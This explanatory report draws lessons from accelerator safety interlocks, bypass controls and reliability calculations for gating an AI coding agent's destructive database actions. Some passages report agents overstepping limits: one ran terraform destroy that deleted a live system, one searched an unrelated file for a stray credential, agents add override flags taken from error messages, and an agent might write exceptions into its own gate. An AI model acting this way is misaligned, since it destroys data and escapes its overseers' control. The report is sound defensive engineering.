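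The seven days take the place of the siren and flashing lights. SLAC needs only two minutes because anyone inside can hear the warning and press a button. The company's warning has to reach people who may be asleep, on holiday or not reading their messages.

The company can also use a software version of the key bank. Each program or developer using the spring copy takes out a key, and the service can't delete the copy while any key is out. For this to work, the database has to refuse connections from anyone without a key, just as the tunnel door keeps out anyone without one.

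If a program crashes without returning its key, it is safer to keep blocking the deletion until a person has found out what happened than to let the key expire. An expired key would count as returned even if its program was still working.

### What an approver has to see

Many agent tools leave the final check to a person. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that sits between an agent and the developer's computer. The tool checks each action against a written policy, then allows the action, denies it or prompts the user, who sees the exact action proposed.

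In a test with 14 actions, AgentWall made the expected decision on 13. It blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked a person, because a rule against erasing the whole disk also matched that folder's path. A script submitted all the actions, so the test shows how well AgentWall sorts them, but not how well people decide when asked.

Seeing the exact command may not help approvers much. In the July incident, an approver would have seen a `diff` command with a long database address. Grigorev knew the agent was about to run `terraform destroy` but believed the command would remove only duplicates.

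The approver needs to see the effect of the action, as measured by the service. "Delete volume 3d2c?" gives the approver almost nothing to judge. A more useful request would show that the deletion removes 212,000 customer records, that the last order arrived in May, that no program has connected for 30 days, and that the service restored a backup this morning. The agent's reason for the deletion should follow these facts and be clearly separated from them, because a plausible reason can make people less likely to check.

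The approval should also cover only what the person saw. Madden (2026), writing for the company behind Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, contrasts two versions of its software. With the older `--accept-data-loss` option, users accepted whatever a command turned out to destroy. In Prisma 8, users who confirm an update accept only the destructive operations listed in the current plan.

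### Approval by habit

People also get used to approving requests. If the company's agent asks for permission 60 times a day and 1 request in 2,000 is dangerous, the approver will see a dangerous one about once every 33 working days. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.95% of the time and would see no sign of the risk in an ordinary week.

The company can reduce this problem by sending approvers fewer requests, since asking people to be more careful does little. Exact rules can settle most requests, and actions that are easy to reverse need no approval. If these measures cut the requests from 60 a day to 1 and all the dangerous ones remained, about 1 request in 33 would be dangerous. The approver would then have a good reason to read each one. The company could also occasionally send a harmless fake request that a careful approver would refuse, and check whether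 it is refused.

A prompt might never reach a person. Madden points out that when some older database tools refuse a command, the error message includes the option that overrides the refusal. An agent trying to finish its task can read the message and add the option.

Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, and suggests requiring a person to type the volume's name or approve by text message or email. Most agents could type the name themselves. Approval by text message or email is better, provided the agent can't read the approver's messages.

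Another option is for the approver to hold the credential. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. The agent can prepare a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs every destructive command personally. No destructive command runs unless Grigorev acts, and the agent can't skip that step. But a tired person can still paste in a command without reading it, and their credential may allow far more than the task requires.

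The company can reduce that risk by splitting the authority. The service holds the database credential, and the approver holds a separate key that permits only the action on the screen. Neither can delete anything alone, much as SLAC's searcher and operator have to press their buttons together. Prisma plans a remote service that would run database changes without giving the developer or the agent the password. That service could first test a change on a copy of the live database.

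### When the area has no walls

The team searching a tunnel knows where the tunnel ends, because the walls are solid and the drawings show every door, and a person is large enough to see. The company's database has no such boundary. A spreadsheet in the accounts department may read from the spring copy, or a business customer's own software may download a file from it every quarter. Some of these uses may not appear in any list the company has.

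The list of connections from step 3 helps, but it shows only past use, so it can miss someone who will need the database later. Blocking access for seven days can also miss users, because a billing job that runs once a month has roughly a three in four chance of not running in any given week. A 35-day wait would catch that job but could still miss a yearly tax report. If nobody complains during the wait, the company has learned only that nobody noticed the database was missing. Where storage is cheap, the company can keep an archived copy for another year.

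The company can also put the equivalent of a wall between test and live systems by keeping them in separate accounts, with no credential that works in both. If an agent in the test account mistakes one system for another, it can then destroy only test data.

Grigorev had added a new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised against it. A command meant for the new site could therefore delete the course platform.

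### Changes between the check and the action

A search shows only that the tunnel was empty at the time, so locked doors keep it empty until the beam comes on. The Hanoi institute didn't lock the room, and the director walked back in after the check.

Computer security calls this gap "time of check to time of use". In Grigorev's account, for example, Terraform's state file didn't list the live system when Grigorev asked the agent to remove the duplicates. By the time the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the file had changed to include it, so the command deleted the live system.

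A version check can detect such a change. The database gives the target a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose the number is 41 when the service starts its checks. The service's final command deletes the target only if the number is still 41. The database must compare the numbers and delete the target in one indivisible step, or another program could change the target in between. If the number is now 42, the deletion fails and the service starts its checks again.

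In Prisma 8, each database carries a marker that identifies its current structure, and a planned change to that structure won't run unless the marker matches the structure the change was written for. Madden says this stops a change sent to the wrong address, but it does so only if the two databases have different structures. A test copy often has exactly the same structure as the live database, and therefore the same marker, so the company would still need to check which database it was changing.

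A lock prevents changes instead of detecting them, but it makes other programs wait to use the locked table. If the service locked the live customer table during a 30-minute backup test, the web shop would stop for that long. The service should therefore do the slow checks first, then take the lock, repeat the quick checks and act within seconds. SLAC's two-minute limit after the inner gate closes also keeps the last part of the search short.

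Locks can also fail. If the service crashes while holding a lock, other programs could wait forever, so many systems make locks expire. But a lock can then expire while the service is only paused, for example if an overloaded server stalls it for a minute. Another program starts using the table, and when the service resumes, it deletes the table as if its lock were still valid. To prevent this, the database can number each lock and reject any command with an old number.

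Neither method covers changes outside the database. For example, during an outage a developer might edit a setting on the web shop's server to make the shop use the spring copy. The copy's version number won't change until an order arrives, and a lock on the copy doesn't prevent the edit. The service can read that setting as one of its last checks, but only if someone thought to include it.

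## Control of changes, bypasses and periodic tests

A wiring error or an edited rule can remove an interlock's protection without any visible sign until someone needs it. Accelerator laboratories therefore control who may alter the interlock, record every temporary bypass and test the whole system at set intervals.

### A backup power supply that disabled an interlock

The Spallation Neutron Source (SNS), an accelerator in Tennessee, fires protons at a target to produce neutrons for experiments. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Discovery of Non-Operable Safety System during Testing* (2013) describes what happened after an SNS engineer asked in November 2011 to add backup power supplies to the PPS to make it more reliable.

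The PPS had two redundant controllers, A and B, meant to be separate so that one fault couldn't disable both. The new design mounted their power wiring on one rail with a shared ground connection. On 2 April 2013 a technician fitted a small metal connector that should have joined the shared wiring to ground, but a tiny gap remained. Voltages in the wiring then drifted, and both controllers for one segment of the accelerator kept sending the same signals even when conditions changed.

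The test after the installation missed the fault. The written instruction was to "verify that all 24 VDC returns are tied to building ground", with no method specified. The technician used a meter that buzzes when two points are connected. It buzzed only because of a stray 16 volts in the wiring, and the technician didn't look at the reading. Nobody then tested whether the interlock could still stop the beam.

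The accelerator ran at about 850 kilowatts through April and May, according to the Spallation Neutron Source's *USI Evaluation for the PPS Redundant 24 Volt Power Supply Failure*. On 31 July, 120 days after the installation, technicians triggered a trip from an experiment area during an annual test, and the beam injector didn't shut off. Operators had started running some beam after the summer maintenance, before this test was complete. Locked doors and barriers were in place, and nobody was hurt.

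### From request to return to service

The laboratory had allowed staff to grade changes to the interlock's design, and this one received too low a grade and too little review. A week after the discovery, it abolished the grades. Under the Spallation Neutron Source's *Configuration Management Procedure for the Following Certified Credited Engineering Controls* (2013), every design change follows the same route:

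1. An engineer prepares the drawings, the reasons for the change and a test that can show whether the interlock works afterwards.
2. The manager of the safety documents checks whether the change needs approval from the Department of Energy.
3. Safety officers and operations staff review it, followed by a committee. The operations manager makes the final decision.
4. The engineer writes instructions for the work, and another competent person reviews them independently.
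5. Technicians take the interlock out of service and make the change. If they find an error in the approved drawings or tests, they stop, and the change goes back for a full review.
6. They run the test from step 1, along with any wider certification that the change requires.
7. They return the interlock to service, and the engineer updates the master drawings.

Replacing a part does not require most of these steps if the new part has the same manufacturer and model number as the old one, or if the laboratory has approved it as equivalent. The replacement still needs an approved test. Any software change that requires a programming computer counts as a design change.

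The procedure also requires the test to show that the whole interlock works, which checking one connection can't do. Oak Ridge concluded that reviewers should consider what an installer might get wrong and specify a test detailed enough to catch it.

### Deciding who has to approve a change

The check in step 2 is part of the unreviewed safety issue (USI) process, which the Department of Energy requires of its accelerator laboratories. Staff ask whether a planned change, even a temporary one, or a discovered condition creates an accelerator hazard that the approved safety envelope doesn't adequately cover. The department must approve a planned change in advance if it would create such a hazard or exceed the envelope's limits. If staff discover such a hazard in a running machine, they must suspend the affected operations immediately.

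The USI process determines whether the laboratory may approve a change by itself, while the safety analysis establishes that the change is safe. *Unreviewed Safety Issue (USI) Process* (Hays, 2024) gives two examples from the procedure at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. An unexpected hole in the accelerator's shielding needs a formal evaluation, but a worker without a helmet under a crane doesn't, because the problem is unrelated to the controls on accelerator hazards.

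After the SNS failure, staff worked through six questions about the fault. They answered no when asked whether it made an accident more likely, because they considered how often accidents would occur without any protection from the PPS. They answered yes only when asked whether safety equipment had become more likely to malfunction. With that reasoning, if the form had covered only accidents, staff would have found no problem with an interlock that couldn't stop the beam. The company should likewise check whether each change could make the gate fail, as well as whether it could make the agent more dangerous.

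A new accelerator also needs a readiness review before its first beam tests and before routine operation. The reviewers check that the equipment, staff and procedures are ready. The laboratory chooses the reviewers, but the US Department of Energy's 2014 guide recommends people who have little current involvement in the project and are reasonably independent of it. The guide also suggests further reviews after a major upgrade or a long shutdown.

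When the department wrote that guide, it had to approve each start. The 2026 order only requires the laboratory to inform the department beforehand, so more now depends on the reviewers' independence. The company could hold a similar review before it first connects the agent to the live database, using engineers who didn't build the gate and won't benefit from an early launch.

### Unauthorised work at Jefferson Lab

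On 18 December 2013, Jefferson Lab staff were investigating why part of the accelerator wouldn't enter the mode for searching the tunnel. *Loss of PSS Configuration Management on Box Supply* (2014) reports that they found a magnet's power supply connected to a test box. Someone had disconnected the supply from the personnel safety system, the laboratory's name for its PPS. The box could imitate the safety system's permits, so the supply could turn on without the real ones.

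The worker had been doing maintenance and said the supply was locked off at the time. The area had already passed its certification, so the safety connection had to stay in place. The supervisor had given the instructions verbally, and the worker forgot this requirement. The cable was poorly labelled and out of view. The written procedure didn't mention it, and the worker had no training in the safety system.

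The supply belonged to a different group from the one that maintained the interlocks. Mahoney's *Personnel Safety Systems Integrity Management* describes labels that tell people to contact the safety group before removing such equipment. The company has similar shared parts. A developer tidying up might delete an old account without knowing that the gate uses it to look up live systems.

### What a bypass record holds

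Some work does require a bypass. For example, the company may want the agent to delete an old orders table that is still in live use, which the gate forbids. The Department of Energy's guide recommends that an engineer who knows the interlock and a specialist who knows the hazard both review a bypass, and that the record contain the following:

| Entry | Example for the company's gate |
|---|---|
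| Expected expiry date | Saturday at 6 p.m. |
| Equivalent protection | A tested copy of the table where the agent can't reach it |
| Validation test | With the bypass on, the gate still refuses to delete a different live table |
| Equipment used and marked-up drawings | The exact edit to the rule, with its version number |
| Test results after removal | The gate again refuses to delete live tables |

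Fermilab's *Radiation Safety Interlock Systems* (2007) also requires staff to test a bypass after fitting it and before the beam returns, to confirm that the bypass affects only the intended part. Staff list all bypasses at least once a year, which should reveal any forgotten ones.

For equipment outside its personnel safety system, Jefferson Lab's *Interlock Bypass Program* uses an electronic log that emails the equipment's owner about each bypass. Whoever installed the bypass has to remove it by the date in the log or change the date. The company can be stricter and have the gate end each bypass at its expiry time, so that a forgotten one doesn't stay in place.

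When engineers connect a software development computer to a safety controller to inspect or change its program, the computer may accidentally bypass the interlock by leaving the controller in a state that allows beam. The department's guide therefore says to keep such computers and test boxes disconnected during beam operation. Staff may connect them when no beam is running in the area under test, provided they protect the neighbouring areas. Before the beam returns, they should verify that the program hasn't changed, put the system into a safe mode and make sure the area has been searched.

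The company's equivalent is an administrator's console that can edit the gate's rules or simulate an approval. The company should suspend the agent while anyone has that console open. Before the agent restarts, the service should compare its rules with the approved copy and cancel any simulated approvals.

### A fatal trick at Soreq

An unrecorded bypass can continue for years. One contributed to a death on 21 June 1990 at a plant in Soreq, Israel, that sterilized medical products and spices with gamma rays from radioactive cobalt. Unlike an accelerator, cobalt cannot be switched off, so the machine lowered the source into a deep pool of water to make the room safe.

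*The Radiological Accident in Soreq* (1993), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how jammed cartons stopped a radioactive source as it was being lowered into its pool. A badly adjusted switch indicated that the source was in the pool, but a radiation alarm indicated that it wasn't. The operator trusted the switch because it had never failed, whereas the alarm had sounded falsely about three years earlier. He unplugged the radiation monitor to silence the alarm.

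This should have kept the door locked, since operators had to test the monitor before they could open it. But they had learned that turning the console's power on and off while holding the test button produced electrical pulses that imitated the monitor's signal. He did this, entered and worked near the source for a minute or two. He received between 10 and 20 gray (1,000 to 2,000 rad) and died 36 days later.

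The managers didn't know about the trick. Operators used it because the proper test often had to be repeated several times before the door unlocked. The monitor's detectors lost sensitivity with age, and routine maintenance could have corrected this, but the plant kept no written maintenance records. Afterwards the manufacturer designed a circuit that filters out the false pulses, and the IAEA recommended safety audits at least once a year.

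The company's staff will have a similar incentive if the gate often blocks legitimate work. An engineer with a deadline might find that the gate allows the deletion of any table whose name begins with "test", and tell colleagues to rename tables before deleting them. The company should close that loophole, but also look for the false blocks that made people want it, because otherwise they may find another.

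### Proof tests and their intervals

Some failures stay hidden until a test reveals them. Jefferson Lab's *Premature Failure of Electro-Mechanical Switches due to Inadequate Installation* (2014) reports a case from Brookhaven National Laboratory. During a search, staff found two adjacent door switches stuck in the "closed" position, so neither would have detected an open door. Poor installation had let the doors damage the switches. The locks and a second set of switches still worked. Brookhaven hadn't asked a mechanical engineer to review the installation, because people thought of the system as mostly electrical.

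Fermilab requires a thorough test of an interlock system at least every six months while the system is in use, with one month's grace. The test covers every key, door switch and shutoff device, and no beam may run during it. Fermilab also tests the people who search the tunnels. On average at least once every four operating weeks, staff hide a dummy in an enclosure, preferably where someone could have been working, and see whether the searchers find it.

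The department's guide allows a laboratory to extend the interval between two tests by up to 25%, so a yearly test can take place as late as 15 months after the previous one. A laboratory should justify the extension and use it only occasionally. If it used the full extension every time, it would do only four tests in five years. A longer interval also lets a hidden fault persist longer, which makes the interlock more likely to fail when someone needs it.

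A known weakness can justify more frequent testing. After the 2013 failure, the SNS planned to test the affected functions every week, and never more than 18.3 days apart, until engineers could remove the shared connection.

The guide isn't binding, and the department has since twice replaced the order it accompanied, first with *DOE O 420.2D, Safety of Accelerators* (Epps, 2022) and then with the 2026 order. The department doesn't appear to have published a newer guide, so the 25% extension is still useful advice but not a current legal limit.

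### What counts as an agent's configuration

The company needs an approved record of everything that affects what the agent can do or what the gate will block. It should then decide in advance which changes require a retest:

| Part | Example of a change | Retest before the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rules and software | An exception for archived tables | Full proof test of the gate |
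| Permissions and credentials | A new access token | Full proof test, including everything the token can do |
| Tools and outside interfaces | The hosting provider adds a new way to delete volumes | Full proof test, with the new route added |
| Records that the gate reads | The list of live systems moves to another server | Every rule that uses the list |
| Model version and settings | The vendor releases a new version | The agent's behaviour, and also the gate if it uses this model as a judge |
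| Prompt and agent framework | Shorter instructions | The agent's behaviour |

Zhang and colleagues found that the same model can behave differently in another framework, so the framework belongs on the list. Tool descriptions also belong there because the model relies on them to choose which tool to call.

A behaviour test measures how often the agent requests something forbidden, and the proof test checks whether the gate blocks such requests. The company needs both, even if the agent does well on the behaviour test.

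The SNS rule for identical parts is harder to apply to AI models. Two switches with the same part number should behave alike, but a vendor may update an AI model without changing its name. The company should therefore record the exact version and ask the vendor to keep it fixed. If the vendor can't do that, the company has to assume the model may have changed and regularly repeat a short behaviour test.

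### A proof test that sends forbidden requests

A check of one connection missed the SNS fault, which showed up when technicians tried to stop the beam. The company's proof test should likewise send forbidden requests through the same accounts, network and service the agent uses. Testing a copy of the gate on a developer's laptop would miss an incorrect permission in the live system.

The company can't risk its real customer records, so it creates a small database of invented customers in the live account and registers it as a live system. The gate must treat this decoy exactly like the real database, without any special rule for it. The test then has six steps:

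1. From the agent's machine, a script asks the service to delete the decoy. It also tries every other known route, including a direct request to the hosting provider and an update that overwrites every row.
2. It presents approvals that should not work, such as one that has expired, one that it has already used and one for a different table.
3. It disconnects the gate from the provider's records and repeats a deletion request, which the gate should now refuse because it can't check the target.
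4. After each attempt, a separate account checks that the decoy's data and backups are intact. A message saying "blocked" isn't enough.
5. The script requests a deletion that the gate should allow, using a second decoy that isn't registered as live. If this fails too, the earlier refusals may have come from a broken connection or an expired password.
6. Staff restore the connections, remove the test approvals and compare the configuration with the approved record before the agent resumes work.

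The script has to send each forbidden request directly, because a well-behaved agent might refuse to make it and leave the gate untested. If the gate latches after a block, a person has to reset it between requests, or the later ones would test only the latch.

A script covers only the routes people have listed. The company can also let a capable model search for others in an isolated copy of the system that contains no customer data or live credentials. This search may find a forgotten route, but it can't prove that none remain. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs.

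### When the model changes every week

Many accelerator interlocks get a full test once a year, and change rules keep them mostly the same between tests. An agent's model, prompt and tools may change every week, and two days of manual testing after each change would add up to 104 days a year. A 20-minute automated proof test could run every night and after every change to the gate.

Frequent tests still leave a gap when someone else makes the change. Suppose the company tests at midnight, and at noon the hosting provider adds a new way to delete volumes. The agent could use this unguarded route for 12 hours before the next test, which would miss it unless someone had added the route to the script. The company can ask the provider for advance notice of changes, but a credential that permits only named operations gives better protection, because new operations are forbidden by default.

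Another problem is that the company's agent may write the code that configures its own gate. Accelerators have no close parallel, because the beam can't rewrite the interlock. While preparing a routine update, the agent might add an exception that lets it finish a blocked job. A hurried reviewer could miss the exception if it is one line among 300.

The company can keep the gate's rules in a separate repository where the agent may propose changes but can't install them. The service would load only a version that a named person has approved and digitally signed with a key the agent can't access. The reviewer should see changes to the rules separately from the rest of the code. Someone other than the agent should write the expected test results, because an agent that misunderstood a rule could repeat the mistake in its test.

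A solver like Progent's could flag any rule change that allows new calls. But the company should also test changes that only tighten the rules, because a change meant as an improvement can still cause problems, as the backup power supplies at the SNS did. Only a proof test can show that the installed gate enforces a new rule, since the solver checks just the rule's logic.

### Freezing the gate while the model changes

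The company can avoid much of this retesting by keeping the gate small and unchanged. A rule such as "never delete a volume on the live list" doesn't depend on which model sends the request, so the company could change the model every week without changing the gate. The last proof test would still apply as long as the credentials, records and outside interfaces also stayed the same.

This works less well if the gate includes a model as judge. Even if the company leaves the gate unchanged, with the judge at a fixed version, it would have to measure the judge's error rate again for a new agent. The earlier measurement used requests from the old agent, and the new one may phrase its requests differently or try actions that the judge has never seen.

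The gate also has to change over time, because its software needs security patches and the live list has to include new databases. The company can let staff add a database to the list immediately, since a mistaken entry only blocks a deletion. Removing a database should require the full review, because it then loses its protection. Patches should follow the same process as other changes to the gate. If the company has to install one urgently, it should suspend the agent.

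A frozen gate also doesn't protect against routes that bypass it. The agent at PocketOS looked for a stray token in an unrelated file. The old model may never have done this, but a more capable one might. Each time the company changes the model, it should search again for credentials that the agent can reach, even if the gate passed its proof test the night before.

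## Calculating how reliable an interlock is

A passed proof test shows only that an interlock worked when staff tested it. Safety engineers also estimate how likely it is to fail when someone needs it, which helps them decide how many channels to install and how often to test them. The same calculation covers only some of the ways an agent's gate can fail.

### One channel

A channel is one complete path from sensor to shutoff device. Fail-safe wiring turns many of its failures into trips, which people notice at once. The calculation covers the remaining failures, such as a door switch stuck in the "closed" position. These dangerous failures stay hidden until someone runs a proof test or the interlock has to act, which is called a demand.

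Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) from these two numbers:

1. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is almost exactly λt.
2. The probability therefore climbs in a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next.
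3. A demand may come at any moment, so the PFD is the average height of that line, λT/2.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years, and staff test the channel once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. The PFD is then 4.4 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 230. It is that high because a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. Monthly tests would cut the PFD to about 1 in 2,700.

The formula assumes that λ stays constant and that each test finds every fault, but neither is guaranteed. At Brookhaven, the doors were damaging their switches, and at the SNS, the test after installation missed the fault.

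### Two channels and their common causes

Suppose that either of two channels can stop the beam. If they fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λT)²/3. With the same numbers, that is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 39,000. Squaring the single-channel average gives (λT)²/4, which is slightly too low because both channels' failure probabilities are highest at the same time, late in the interval.

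Real channels share power supplies, software, rooms and maintenance staff. Engineers use β for the share of failures that disable both channels at once. (This is not the β that stood for a judge's miss rate earlier.) Common-cause failures act like a single channel with failure rate βλ, and the rest occur independently at rate (1 − β)λ. The safety consultancy exida combines the two parts in one formula:

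PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

| Arrangement | PFD | Roughly | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 230 | SIL 2 |
| Pair, β = 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 39,000 | SIL 4 |
| Pair, β = 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4,100 | SIL 3 |
| Pair, β = 50% | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 460 | SIL 2 |

With β at 5%, common causes account for 90% of the pair's PFD. Eliminating every independent failure would lower the PFD only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. With β at 50%, adding a second channel only halves the PFD.

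The last column uses the bands of IEC 61508, which Carrone, in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, sets out for accelerator engineers:

| Level | PFD, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if protection is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

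"Rare" means at most one demand a year. A low PFD alone does not qualify an interlock for a SIL, because the standard also has requirements for the hardware's design and for how carefully engineers develop the software.

Repairs can add more to the PFD than everything else in the calculation. Lundteigen and Rausand consider an independent pair with the same λ and T, in which each repair takes a month. Leaving the hazard on during repairs, with both channels disconnected, adds 1.5 × 10⁻³ to the PFD, 57 times what hidden failures contribute. Turning the hazard off during repairs avoids this increase. The company should likewise suspend its agent whenever the gate is out of service.

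### Calculations at SLAC and the European Spallation Source

Real interlocks often don't match the simple pair described in textbooks. Tao and colleagues found no standard formula for the layout of SLAC's emergency-off button, which has one controller, two valves and two stoppers. They compared it with two layouts that do have formulas, one less reliable than the real interlock and one more reliable. Common-cause failures dominated both results, so the two were close, and the team used the more pessimistic one.

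SLAC often has three or four stoppers for an electron beam. A single cause is less likely to disable all of them than to disable two, so the method multiplies the common-cause term by 0.5 for three devices and 0.3 for four, if any one device is enough to stop the beam. In the example with β at 5%, a third channel would cut that term from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The analysis also showed that the interlock that cuts power to SLAC's RF equipment was vulnerable to a loss of control power, so Tao and colleagues proposed monitoring the supply and alerting operators if it failed. One chain in this interlock acts on a device that SLAC had modified. No handbook gives a failure rate for the modified device, but SLAC could work it out from 20 years of service records. No handbook covers the company's gate either, so the company should record every fault it finds there.

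Weng, Rejzek and colleagues (2025) report a larger calculation in *Hardware integrity assessment of the distributed Fast Beam Interlock System (FBIS)*. This interlock protects equipment at the European Spallation Source, a neutron source under construction in Lund, Sweden. The laboratory allows a typical protection function up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. It initially gives 70% of that allowance to the sensors, 10% to the logic and 20% to the shutoff devices.

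The logic's calculated failure rate was 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 1,300 years. That is just under its limit of 10⁻⁷, so the assumptions matter. They include a β of 2%, yearly tests that find every fault, and repairs that take eight hours. For modules without a detailed analysis, Weng and colleagues assumed that half of all failures are dangerous.

The laboratory has about 1,300 protection functions to analyse, and the work had taken more than five years by 2025. It has confirmed that hundreds of functions meet their targets and found others that needed a redesign or additional features.

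At DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, engineers also have to improve a design if its calculated failure rate exceeds the target. Rathjen (2025), in *Personnel Interlock systems*, writes that SIL 3 functions with mechanical parts must be tested at least monthly, compared with yearly at SIL 2. Opening an interlocked door every month is often impractical, so DESY can use electronic switches that continually test themselves.

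### Ariane 501

All these calculations treat failures as random events in hardware. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, had duplicate hardware that failed for another reason. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two identical units for measuring its movement, one active and one on standby. They ran the same software, and the failure went as follows:

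1. The software tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large.
2. The software responded to the error by shutting down its unit, as its specification required. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped 72 milliseconds later.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke apart.

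The software came from Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal speed early in its flight. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three could not get too large. The specification omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the units on it. The calculation that failed wasn't useful after lift-off.

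Both units were in working order when they shut down. The board criticized a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, where switching to a backup makes sense. For this error, β was effectively 100%, so ten identical units would all have failed the same way.

A second copy of the company's gate would protect against a crashed server but not against a mistake in a rule. Reusing the gate with a new agent also carries the Ariane risk. Suppose the gate checks only the first table named in each request, and the old agent never named more than one. If the new agent deletes tables in batches, the gate checks the first table in each batch and allows the other deletions unchecked.

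Carrone explains why the usual arithmetic can't predict such errors. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic, meaning that people introduced them in the specification, design or code. No handbook can supply a failure rate λ for them. A SIL therefore sets how rigorously software must be developed, but even following that process perfectly doesn't prove that the software meets the target.

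### Hidden faults and misjudgements in a gate

The company's gate can fail in two different ways. A faulty update might empty the list of live systems, so that the gate allows every deletion until someone finds the problem, as with a stuck door switch. Or a model acting as judge might misclassify one request and allow it, even though nothing is broken and the model would block the next one.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls a day and one call in 10,000 is hazardous. The gate then faces a demand every ten days on average, or 36.5 a year. That is far too often for the PFD, which engineers use when there is at most one demand a year.

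If the gate develops hidden faults at the single channel's λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested yearly, multiplying 36.5 demands a year by the PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³ gives 0.16 disasters a year. This is misleading because it includes about 18 missed calls for each breakdown, and the company might not survive the first. The breakdown rate, about 0.0088 a year, is a more useful estimate of how often disaster would strike, because a hazardous call would almost always arrive between a breakdown and the next yearly test.

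With nightly tests, a breakdown would last 12 hours on average, with a 5% chance that a hazardous call arrives in that time. The company could expect a disaster from a hidden fault about once in 2,300 years, but only if λ really were that low.

Suppose the judge misses one hazardous call in 1,000 through misjudgement. The chance of at least one such miss in a year is then 3.6%, or about one miss every 27 years. That falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 per year, a band in which Jefferson Lab rated the risk of a fatal beam strike unacceptable. To get below 1 in 10,000 per year, the judge would have to miss fewer than about three hazardous calls in a million.

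Nightly testing doesn't lower the risk of a misjudgement. The judge will pass a test of five forbidden requests 99.5% of the time, and there is nothing to repair afterwards. The company can lower the risk by giving the judge better information, by replacing its judgement with an exact rule, or by reducing the number of hazardous calls.

### How many trials a low miss rate needs

The company needs evidence for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 before relying on it. If the true rate is p, the chance that the judge blocks n independent hazardous requests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001 and n at 2,995, that chance is 5%. About 3,000 trials without a miss therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the judge misses once, the company would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same rate. Supporting a rate below three in a million takes about a million trials without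 a miss.

Ray's comparison of judges used far fewer. Only 35 of its 132 instructions were violations, and Ray used about half of those violations at a time to set the threshold. The method needs at least 19 violations to guarantee a 5% limit, even for a judge that misses none. This probably explains why every judge blocked everything at that limit.

The trials also have to represent the requests the gate will receive. Three thousand rewordings of the same 50 requests provide little more evidence than the 50 do. At 36.5 hazardous calls a year, collecting 3,000 real ones would take 82 years. The company could run the agent in an isolated copy of its system, but it would take about 30 million calls to produce 3,000 hazardous ones. In practice, the company has to write hazardous requests or provoke the agent into making them, and these may differ from the hazardous requests the agent makes in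 ordinary work.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), similarly advises developers to derive the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the confidence they want. The results hold only if the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system meets in use. Many trained models also give the same output whenever they receive the same input. If the judge is one of them, the chance of a failure depends on which requests arrive, and a request that it misses once may get through every time.

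The results apply only to the judge and the agent that took part, so a new version of either needs new trials.

A deliberate attacker weakens the evidence more, because attackers look for requests that the judge gets wrong. Ray proves that if an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η on each of H calls, the guaranteed limit on the overall risk rises by H × η. Suppose a judge's overall risk is guaranteed to be at most 1% over ten calls. An attacker who can add 20 percentage points to the miss rate on each call raises that limit to 201%, which guarantees nothing. A stricter threshold can restore the guarantee, but only if someone has verified an upper limit on η that is smaller than the miss rate allowed per call.

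### Why a second judge may add little

If two judge models each miss 1 hazardous call in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both would miss the same call only 1 time in a million. But models often make the same mistakes, because they are trained on similar text and are given the same request.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often this happens. Nine models labelled the same texts, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

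The study converts this into an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number above about 2.6.

If a gate blocks a call when either judge objects, the chance that both miss a hazardous call is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each judge's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.391, both judges miss about 1 in 2,600 hazardous calls. Adding the second judge makes misses 2.6 times rarer, but would make them 1,000 times rarer if the judges' errors were independent. For rare errors, ρ corresponds to β for a pair of channels, and 39% is far above the 2% at the European Spallation Source.

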